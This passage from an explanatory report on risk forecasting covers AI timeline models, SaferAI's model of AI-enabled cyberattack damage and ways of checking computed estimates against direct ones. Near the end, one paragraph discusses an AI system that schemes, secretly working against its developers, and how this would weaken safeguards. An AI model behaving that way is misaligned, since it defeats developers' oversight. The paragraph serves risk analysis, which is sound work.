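log₂(24 ÷ 0.5) × 6 months = 5.6 × 6 months = 33.5 months,

or October 2029. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

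| Input | Low to high | Earliest date | Latest date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 to 9 months | November 2028 | March 2031 | 28 months |
| Uplift now | 1.2 to 2.5 | January 2029 | June 2030 | 17 months |
| Change in each successive doubling time | 10% shorter to 10% longer | March 2029 | July 2030 | 16 months |
| Uplift needed | 10 to 50 | February 2029 | April 2030 | 15 months |

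The doubling time matters most because it multiplies the entire estimate of the time remaining, whereas current and required uplift affect that estimate only through a logarithm. For example, raising the required uplift from 10 to 50 adds fewer than two and a half doublings.

This ranking depends on the input ranges as well as the formula. If the analyst had confidently put the doubling time between 5.5 and 6.5 months, that input would have moved the date by only 5.6 months, less than any other. Overconfidence about an input can therefore hide its importance. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Astral Codex Ten suggests that giving the rate of algorithmic progress a full probability distribution might have revealed how much the forecast depended on it.

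Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of several inputs changing together. The wait is 16 months if the doubling time is four months and the current uplift is 2.5, but 62 months if the doubling time is nine months and the uplift is 1.2. A simulation that samples all the inputs at once includes such cases, but how often they occur depends on how the analyst assumes the inputs are related.

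### The full model

The AI Futures Project's full model adds a feedback loop: better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. In outline, each simulated history repeats four steps:

1. Combine human programmers and AI agents into one amount of coding labour.
2. Combine coding labour with computing power to get the rate of experiments.
3. Multiply by *research taste*, the ability to choose experiments worth running.
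4. Use the result to improve the software, which raises effective compute and the AI's abilities for the next round.

The second step uses a formula that lets a shortage of computing power hold back research even when coding is very fast. In one simple version, with labour L and computing power C measured relative to today,

experiments = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C).

If coding labour rises 20-fold and computing power stays the same, the number of experiments rises only 1.9-fold. Any further speedup in research would have to come from more chips or better research taste.

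Some of this structure extrapolates far beyond any evidence. For example, Lifland estimates that the best human researchers' taste in choosing experiments is worth about four times the median researcher's. If the value of taste keeps multiplying at the same rate, an AI three times as far above the median as the best humans would have taste worth 4³ = 64 times the median researcher's. No one knows whether any experiments are that much better than the ones a median researcher would choose.

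Each author supplies a distribution for the uncertain inputs, and a Monte Carlo simulation turns these into a distribution of dates. The August version can use time horizon, coding uplift or the leading AI company's revenue to set the level of ability needed for an automated coder. All three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the AI Futures Project admits that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

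The authors then adjust the model's output by hand, so the published forecasts partly reflect their own judgment. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model, because this worked before. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he now thinks his own forecast of 2030 looks better. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

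The forecasts have moved in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the model published in December 2025 put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, both several years later than in the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. But the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had become earlier, moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

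### The November 2026 update

The largest change followed a report that METR released on November 5. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that of previous years, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

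Lifland and his co-authors converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). Even if the 80% is exactly right, applying the same calculation to METR's range gives an acceleration anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

Speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In the simple formula for experiments, coding labour would have to rise 5.7-fold to produce that speedup if nothing else changed. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

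The update forecasts a new milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
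| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only histories that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method is a form of conditioning. The simulation produces many possible histories, and the forecasters discard those that do not match what has happened. This is sound if the model is right and only its inputs were uncertain. But very few of the model's histories had accelerated so fast. If something the model leaves out caused the surprise, the remaining histories match the 1.7 by accident and may predict later events poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in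 May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the acceleration had then grown more slowly than in most of the histories that matched November alone.

Most of the dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would shift their dates together. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

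All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that forecasts should be earlier, but his *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam instead criticises the measurements, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would suggest. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on time horizon, and it also partly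 applies to the November update, since METR measured Anthropic's pace with tests. But the staff surveys and the records of which tasks AI performs are about real work, and extending those trends also gives dates in 2027 or 2028.

### Asking AI researchers for the date

The alternative is to ask experts for the date directly, without using a model. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, did this most recently in 2023. It defined the end point in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without human help. *Full automation of labour* means that, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions require only that such machines be feasible, not that anyone adopt them.

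Machines that can do every task should also be able, or almost able, to do every occupation. But the published median dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the original answers, which also depended on how the question asked for a forecast. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone reached a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated number of years.

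| Median answers | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

For all tasks, the probability reaches 50% in 20 years under one wording and in 40 years under the other. For all occupations, the probability at 50 years is between 10% and 50% under the first wording and 10% under the second. These differences are in the raw medians, so statistical processing didn't create them.

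The two sets of questions differed slightly. People answering the task questions were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation questions came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people of work that seems hard to automate. Neither difference obviously justifies a 69-year gap. Although not everyone answered both sets, the medians show that direct estimates of nearly the same outcome can differ by decades.

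Adamczewski recommends combining the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Readers usually see only the date for tasks, which is the earlier of the two milestones. In a sample of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven reported a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

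## Building a model of cyber risk from AI misuse

Criminals attack computer networks every day, so an estimate of how much damage AI will add can start from records of real attacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built models that do this. Murray and colleagues described its method in December 2025, and a companion paper applied it to nine kinds of attack. The method is meant to let a company or regulator estimate how likely yearly damage is to exceed, for example, $1 billion if an AI system reaches a given test score. AI companies' safety rules mostly set limits on what a system can do, without estimating how much harm would follow.

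The method has six steps:

1. Choose attack scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into components.
3. Estimate each component for attackers who don't use AI.
4. Choose tests that measure relevant AI abilities.
5. Ask experts how each component would change as AI does better on the tests.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

### Nine scenarios

SaferAI described attacks by who carries them out, whom they target and what type of attack they use. This gave about 560 combinations. The team removed those that were unrealistic, historically rare, unlikely to benefit from AI or too similar to others. That left nine:

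| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized organisations | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized businesses | Stealing passwords to sell |
| Professional crime group | Banks and online businesses | Overloading a service with traffic |
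| Professional crime group | Small business | Ransomware |
| Professional crime group | Large business | Ransomware |
| State-level hackers | Small infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| State-level hackers | Large infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| A leading state's top cyber unit | Defence contractor | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, as do the two sabotage scenarios. SaferAI included these pairs to find out whether AI would help attackers take on larger, better-defended targets.

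Narrow scenarios are easier to estimate, but they cover less of the total risk. Adding up all nine would not give the world's losses from cyberattacks.

### The risk equation

Each model calculates

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

The first two components are separate because AI could bring in new criminals, or it could help existing ones make more attempts.

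SaferAI estimates the probability that an attack succeeds using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network. The model treats each relevant objective as a step that either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every step does. Experts judge each step assuming the previous one succeeded. The team leaves out a step if the attack could succeed without it, or if another step already accounts for the same failure.

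Some steps can involve several methods. Suppose there are two, which succeed independently with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. If the attacker needs both, the step succeeds with probability 0.20. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, the probability is 0.70. If the attacker can try only one, it is 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the choice. The formulas leave out methods that nobody listed, which biases the result downwards.

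Here is the whole equation with invented numbers for a ransomware scenario:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Step 2: gain control of it | 0.4 | 0.6 | × 1.5 |
| Step 3: lock the files | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Step 4: prevent recovery from backups | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
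| P(success), all four steps | 0.08 | 0.144 | × 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | × 1.2 |
| **Yearly damage** | **$40 million** | **$156 million** | **× 3.9** |

No component even doubles, but together they almost quadruple the damage.

### The baseline without AI

For the small-business ransomware scenario, SaferAI estimated that ten groups of about ten people each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt succeeds 6.4% of the time and costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly damage is

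10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

The team took these inputs from surveys, police and government reports, and security companies. These sources often disagree. For example, two suggested that about 30% of victims pay a ransom, while a third put the share at 56%. SaferAI used 30%, which gives an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack. Using 56% would raise this to $308,000, but the total cost per attack would rise by only 18%, because most of that cost is the estimated $650,000 victims spend on recovery.

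SaferAI also checked whether the answer was plausible. The inputs imply that each group collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this line of work earned about as much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024. This supports the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated damage, and SaferAI had no similar check on recovery costs.

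Cybersecurity experts reviewed the baselines. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is good evidence that this reviewer was paying attention. However, experts could still miss smaller errors, and SaferAI acknowledges that showing reviewers a finished model may anchor their judgement.

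### From test scores to probabilities

Ideally, the experts would know how often criminals succeed with AI systems of different abilities. There is very little data on this, so SaferAI uses *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. It considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. Most were unsuitable, often because they used multiple-choice questions or had another AI system mark the answers. Murray and colleagues also required that the best AI systems still be well below the maximum score. SaferAI chose two:

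- **Cybench** has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The time that the fastest human team took on each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty.
- **BountyBench** uses real flaws in software, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In *BountyBench* (2025), the best AI agents detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% when told more about them, and repaired 90%.

SaferAI used BountyBench's detection tasks, which are the hardest. The benchmark doesn't rank them by difficulty, so a language model ranked them in four ways and the team combined the rankings.

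The experts then answer questions like the earlier one about malware. They suppose that task X is the hardest one an AI system can solve, then estimate "the likelihood of event Y" when attackers use that system. For the number of groups or the cost of an attack, they estimate an amount instead. Interpolating between their answers for each component gives a curve that relates it to test performance.

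Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so SaferAI has to convert their results before it can use the curve. The best agent on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as if it could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones, so the experts were describing an AI system quite unlike the real one.

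### Nine people and five simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only the small-business ransomware scenario, using the IDEA protocol. The scenario has ten components that AI might affect, and the experts considered five levels of ability for each, so every expert gave 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, the study took about eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

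For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, so the team could compare its answers with the experts':

| | Difference between the model and the experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 6% on average, never more than 15% |
| Quantities, such as the number of criminal groups | The model was often lower, by up to 70% |
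| Increase in total damage | The experts' estimate was much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |

The probability estimates agreed closely, but the totals differed because the model multiplies the quantities together. The same gap could exist in the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates to compare against. SaferAI says its totals may be too low for this reason and advises against using them directly for decisions.

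Neither the experts' estimates nor the language model's were fully consistent. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. The language model sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less, even though it had been told that this system could do everything the weaker one could.

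The width of the experts' ranges was also an inconsistent indicator of their reliability. Someone whose answer is far from everyone else's has reason to be less certain, so SaferAI measured how strongly the width of each expert's range correlated with their distance from the group average. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

### How much damage the models estimate

SaferAI calculated results for two levels of AI. One represents the best systems of late 2025, which had solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench's detection tasks. The other is a "saturated" level, at which AI can solve even the hardest tasks that the experts considered. These are the language model's estimates for small-business ransomware, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

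| | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| P(success) | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The baseline column multiplies best guesses, while the other two columns give the most likely result of a simulation, so the lower figures in those two columns don't show that AI makes attackers less likely to succeed. The two methods give different results because many of the ranges for individual steps extend much further down than up, and a low value at any step pulls down the whole product. For late-2025 AI, the chance of getting into the network is most likely 66%, but it could be as low as 18% or as high as 93%. Multiplying the most likely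 value for every step gives 11%, far above the simulation's 1.6%.

Multiplying the best guesses together at each of the three levels gives yearly damage of about $100 million at baseline, $260 million with late-2025 AI and $590 million at saturation. This method ignores the ranges, but because it treats all three levels alike, it gives a better idea of the trend than comparing the baseline with the simulated figures.

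The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of yearly damage grows from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion as AI improves, but the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th falls from about 200 for late-2025 AI to 96 at saturation. The human experts became more uncertain as AI improved, placing a growing share of their probability on extreme outcomes. They had seen what 2025 AI systems could do but had to guess about saturated ones.

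Of the nine scenarios, phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase from late-2025 AI. The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large businesses, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would mislead or hinder skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artefact of the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

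SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of groups has a most likely value of 10 and limits of 5 and 60, which gives a mean of 17.5. If the language model's estimate then has a most likely value of 12 and limits of 8 and 16, the mean is 12. The most likely value has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by almost a third because the upper limit has dropped from 60 to 16.

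### Which components add the most risk

In the invented example, it's hard to say how much of the extra $116 million comes from having more criminal groups. Raising the number of groups from 20 to 30 adds $20 million if it is the first change and $52 million if it is the last. SaferAI uses *Shapley values*, which share out credit by averaging over every possible order. It applies them to the logarithm of the damage, where multiplication becomes addition and the order no longer matters. If every component increases, each one's share is

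log(its increase) ÷ log(total increase).

The number of groups has a share of log 1.5 ÷ log 3.9, or 30%. The probability of success accounts for 43%, and attempts and damage per success account for 13% each. A component that falls has a negative share.

None of the four main components dominated across SaferAI's nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The explanation generated by the language model was that more attempts would also require more infrastructure and attract more police attention. A component's share of the increase doesn't indicate how large the increase was, so a component could account for 60% of a very small change.

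In the human experts' scenario, late-2025 AI raised the probability of success mainly by helping attackers gain greater access rights on a machine they had already entered. It helped little with moving to other machines. At saturation, AI's contribution was spread more evenly across the steps of the attack.

SaferAI also measured which steps were the main obstacles, by comparing the logarithms of their probabilities. In the invented example, step 2 is the biggest obstacle without AI, accounting for 36% of the total difficulty. With AI, its share falls to 26%, and step 3's share rises from 27% to 36% even though its probability stays at 0.5. Similarly, in the ransomware model, moving between machines overtook gaining access rights as an obstacle. A company deciding where to improve its defences could find this breakdown more useful than the estimate of total damage, and the breakdown doesn't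 depend on the highly uncertain number of criminals.

### Dependence, defences and access

The independence assumption discussed earlier could make the estimates much too low. If the higher probability of success in the invented example increased the number of groups by another 50%, yearly damage would be $233 million instead of $156 million. To model this link, SaferAI would have to ask experts how strong it is.

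SaferAI also assumes in its models that defences don't improve, because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. If companies used AI to halve attackers' chance of success at step 3, yearly damage would be $78 million, and AI would add $38 million to the baseline instead of $116 million.

A third assumption is that attackers have full access to the AI system, either because they can get around its safeguards or because its developer has published it. SaferAI says a later version could multiply its estimate by the probability that they get this access. That would change the estimate considerably for some systems. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, only to trusted defenders. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the company also began an effort costing more than $100 million to secure important software.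 The same advance in AI can therefore strengthen defences before most criminals can use it.

The benchmarks match some components poorly. Neither tests whether an AI system can deceive people, yet the largest estimated increase was for phishing. The language model based that estimate on background information about AI's ability to write personalised emails and research targets. That reasoning may be sound, but the two benchmark scores therefore contributed little. SaferAI also used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom payments, on the grounds that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well attackers can encrypt files. It concedes that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

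### Both benchmarks have run out

The two benchmarks were meant to leave room for AI to improve. When SaferAI ran its final simulations in October 2025, the best system solved a little over half of Cybench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports large gains on many tests. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on the card's cybersecurity results, the model solved all of the 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%.

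BountyBench stayed useful only a little longer. Its public results were out of date when SaferAI used them. When Lorenz and Fritz copied the results for their own study in December 2025, they still included agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released that February. *Antiproof* (2026) then reported that a system built to find software flaws had detected 44 of BountyBench's 46 vulnerabilities, or 96%. The highest previous rate its developers knew of was 20%.

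The Antiproof result isn't fully comparable with the original scores. Antiproof's developers counted a detection when the system's report matched the known flaw, and the language models it used may have been trained on information about some of these flaws. But a benchmark on which a system can score 96% has little room left to measure improvement.

AI has therefore reached roughly the level that SaferAI called saturated, and the estimates for late 2025 no longer describe the best systems. The curves also end at that level. The experts imagined an AI system that could solve the hardest listed task but would usually fail at anything harder, so their answers don't cover much more capable systems.

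SaferAI plans to add other indicators, including *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for an AI system to attack. These may also soon become too easy to measure further progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed every cyber range run by Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. New indicators would need tasks far beyond current systems' abilities, or measurements with no maximum score, such as the time or money an attack requires.

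### Checking the models against real attacks

SaferAI had not compared its models with incident data when it published them. It said it would release all nine completed models and was applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Murray and colleagues report that a ransomware model predicts a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once language models saturate BountyBench. This prediction may now be testable, and the rise should be large enough for companies that track cyberattacks to notice. If no rise appears after criminals have had access to systems that capable for some time, the ransomware model is probably wrong. A rise would be weaker evidence in its favor, since the number of attacks also changes with ransom payments, police action and the value of cryptocurrencies.

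Rapid AI progress makes such tests harder, because criminals may be using a different system by the time a change shows up in crime statistics. Murray and colleagues recommend recording what the best open and closed AI systems can do at each date, since criminals can use the two types in different ways. They also hope to predict the results of controlled experiments in which people attempt cyber tasks with and without AI. These experiments would test the estimates for individual steps, but not those for the number of criminals or the cost of an attack.

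Total losses are a poor measure of AI's effect because they can rise or fall for many other reasons. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests looking for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussions of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in whom fraud operations hire. Such data could show whether AI is affecting the components that SaferAI's models predict it will.

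Incident data will be least helpful for the rarest and most damaging attacks. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. SaferAI recommends modelling such extreme events separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by Halstead and Righetti, does this for self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

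## Checking a computed estimate against a direct one

It could take years of incident data to test a cyber model, and for a catastrophe the data may never come. A direct estimate of the same quantity gives the analyst something to compare the computed figure with straight away. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and looking for the reason can turn up a bad component or a route that the model leaves out. A reasonable procedure is:

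1. Record the expert's direct estimate, and the cases it rests on, before discussing any components.
2. Elicit the components and compute the answer.
3. Work out how far each component would have to move to close the gap on its own.
4. Look for facts that only one of the estimates takes into account, including facts that would widen the gap.
5. Revise whichever estimate those facts affect.
6. Report both estimates, with their original values.

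The direct estimate comes first because people who have already multiplied the component probabilities tend to give the product again as their direct estimate. Most of the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions probably did this.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants the probability that a cyberattack will force a particular hospital group to turn ambulances away for at least a day next year. A security expert says 12%. The expert then estimates four components, each assuming the earlier ones:

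- 0.6 that criminals make a serious attempt
- 0.3 that they get into the network
- 0.4 that they reach the clinical systems
- 0.5 that the hospitals turn ambulances away for at least a day

These multiply to 0.036, less than a third of the direct estimate. Changing a single component would close the gap only if the second were raised to 1, since any of the others would have to exceed 1. Either several components are too low or the chain leaves something out.

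The analyst asks which attacks the expert was thinking of. Several hit a supplier, such as the company that ran the blood tests, and never touched a hospital's own network. The chain has no place for them. The expert gives a probability of 0.08 that an attack stops an essential supplier, and 0.6 that the hospitals then turn ambulances away, so this route has a probability of 0.048. If the two routes are independent, the total is

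1 − (1 − 0.036) × (1 − 0.048) = 0.082.

The direct estimate has a problem too. The expert remembered 12 such cases among 50 similar hospital groups over two years, or 12 per 100 group-years. The analyst looks them up and finds that three lasted only a few hours, which leaves nine.

The two figures are now close, but the analyst keeps checking, because someone who stops as soon as the figures agree will mostly find errors whose correction brings them closer. The analyst then learns that the hospital group recently separated its clinical systems from its office network, and the expert lowers the third component to 0.3.

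| | Computed | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 3.6% | 12% |
| Add attacks on suppliers | 8.2% | 12% |
| Remove the three short incidents | 8.2% | 9% |
| Allow for the separated systems | 7.4% | 9% |

The direct estimate should perhaps fall a little too, because few of the other groups had separated their systems, but the expert has no good basis for saying how much. The ministry should see both figures. Their closeness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expert used the same memories to make the direct estimate and to correct the computed one.

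Each revision had a reason that would hold even if the computed and direct estimates had agreed. If revisions didn't need such a reason, the expert could adjust the components until they multiplied to 12%, much as Edwards suspected his participants of doing when they could see the running total.

If the ministry needs a single number, the analyst can average the two estimates in log-odds, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose the direct odds are typically wrong by a factor of two and the computed odds by a factor of three. Weighting each by the inverse square of its typical log error gives the direct estimate 72% of the weight and produces a combined estimate of 8.5%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful after so much revision.

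### Would experts do better without the model?

SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* led to a debate in 2026 about which kind of estimate to trust. A critic guessed that cybersecurity experts would forecast yearly damage more accurately if SaferAI asked them for it directly, especially if they could examine the AI system itself and not just its test scores. SaferAI's Jakub Kryś addresses the critic as Fabien, probably the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger.

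The main reason was that the model leaves out effects that could each greatly change the total. Attackers may run out of easy targets. Governments may step in if losses soar. Defenders may use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, and companies may then be too slow to install the fixes. An expert who gives a direct estimate can allow for these effects.

Experts may not allow for it, though, or may allow for it by the wrong amount. The newspaper editors in Phillips's experiment gave most of the evidence almost no weight when they had to keep a running total. The critic's argument is stronger for ransomware than for rarer attacks, because experts have seen yearly ransomware losses and can start from them. The argument is also a good reason not to treat a computed total as complete, even if its components are carefully estimated.

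Roger gives an example of such an effect in another discussion, about the risk that an AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. Learning that a system was scheming would suggest that it was more capable of sabotage than its developers had thought, and that they had misunderstood something about its training. The safeguards against it would then probably be weaker too. Someone who estimated the strength of the safeguards separately could easily miss this.

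The critic also objected to Kryś's claim that narrow questions have the benefit of being easier for experts to agree on. If experts agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about the model, and using the analyst's model hides that. Suppose two experts both expect 100 attacks, a 10% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The analyst's model gives $10 million in total damage. But one expert expects $30 million because successful attacks will attract more criminals, while the other expects $5 million because companies will respond quickly. Using the model would make them appear to agree closely, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of six.

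Kryś replied that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different scenarios. They often interpret even narrow questions differently, and a broad question gives them more room to do so. A narrow question fixes the scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the estimate. Kryś conceded that different interpretations might be useful, since averaging them would cover more possibilities, and that SaferAI had not tested this. The two positions are compatible, because if each expert writes down the scenario behind a direct estimate, the analyst can see whether the experts pictured different scenarios or gave different estimates for the same one.

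Kryś also argued that narrow questions are easier, but the laboratory comparisons showed that easier questions don't guarantee a better total. He cited a textbook that relies on three studies from 1988 to 1996. He acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and that SaferAI may lose the gain when it combines the answers.

His best argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that a model shows which step of an attack a defender should make harder, while a direct estimate of total damage doesn't. The critic largely accepted this, and favoured asking experts to explain their forecasts with explicit models. They disagreed about whether the model's output should be the forecast or one of the things an expert considers before making it.

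SaferAI would like to collect both computed and direct estimates and use the direct ones to find where its models are unrealistic. Kryś said the organization had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. A rough version would need little of either, though. Each of the nine people in SaferAI's ransomware study gave 50 best guesses, and one more question at the start would have produced nine direct estimates to compare with the model's.

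### Correcting incoherent answers

In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method intelligence agencies use to split up a judgement, an analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favours the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero. A hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

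Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the technique on 50 British analysts with a little over a year's experience on average. Half had just learned the technique and used it, and the other half worked however they liked. Both groups judged which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the prisoner (such as the languages he spoke), and how common each fact was in each tribe. If the facts are independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

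The analysts who used the technique had a higher average error (0.26) than those who didn't (0.21), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The technique did improve one kind of component judgement, which was how useful each fact was. Its users' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the facts' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. This didn't lead to better answers, perhaps because the method has no sound rule for combining the evidence.

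Both groups' answers were also badly incoherent. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 with the technique and 1.54 without it. Mandel and colleagues therefore applied a *coherence correction*, which changes a person's answers as little as possible to make them obey the rules of probability. For example, answers of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so the correction subtracts 0.05 from each.

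The correction reduced the average error across both groups by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts.

These gains are less impressive next to some simple answers. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 0.135, and repeating each tribe's share of the population, ignoring all 12 facts, would have produced 0.095. The correction worked mostly by shrinking probabilities that were far too high. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it did not do for random numbers.

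A forecaster can apply the same correction to a direct estimate and its components. This takes almost no effort, but it only spreads the gap across the numbers and doesn't explain why they differ. In the hospital forecast, it would have raised the four components and lowered the direct estimate, and the forecaster would still have missed the supplier route.

### When no component explains the gap

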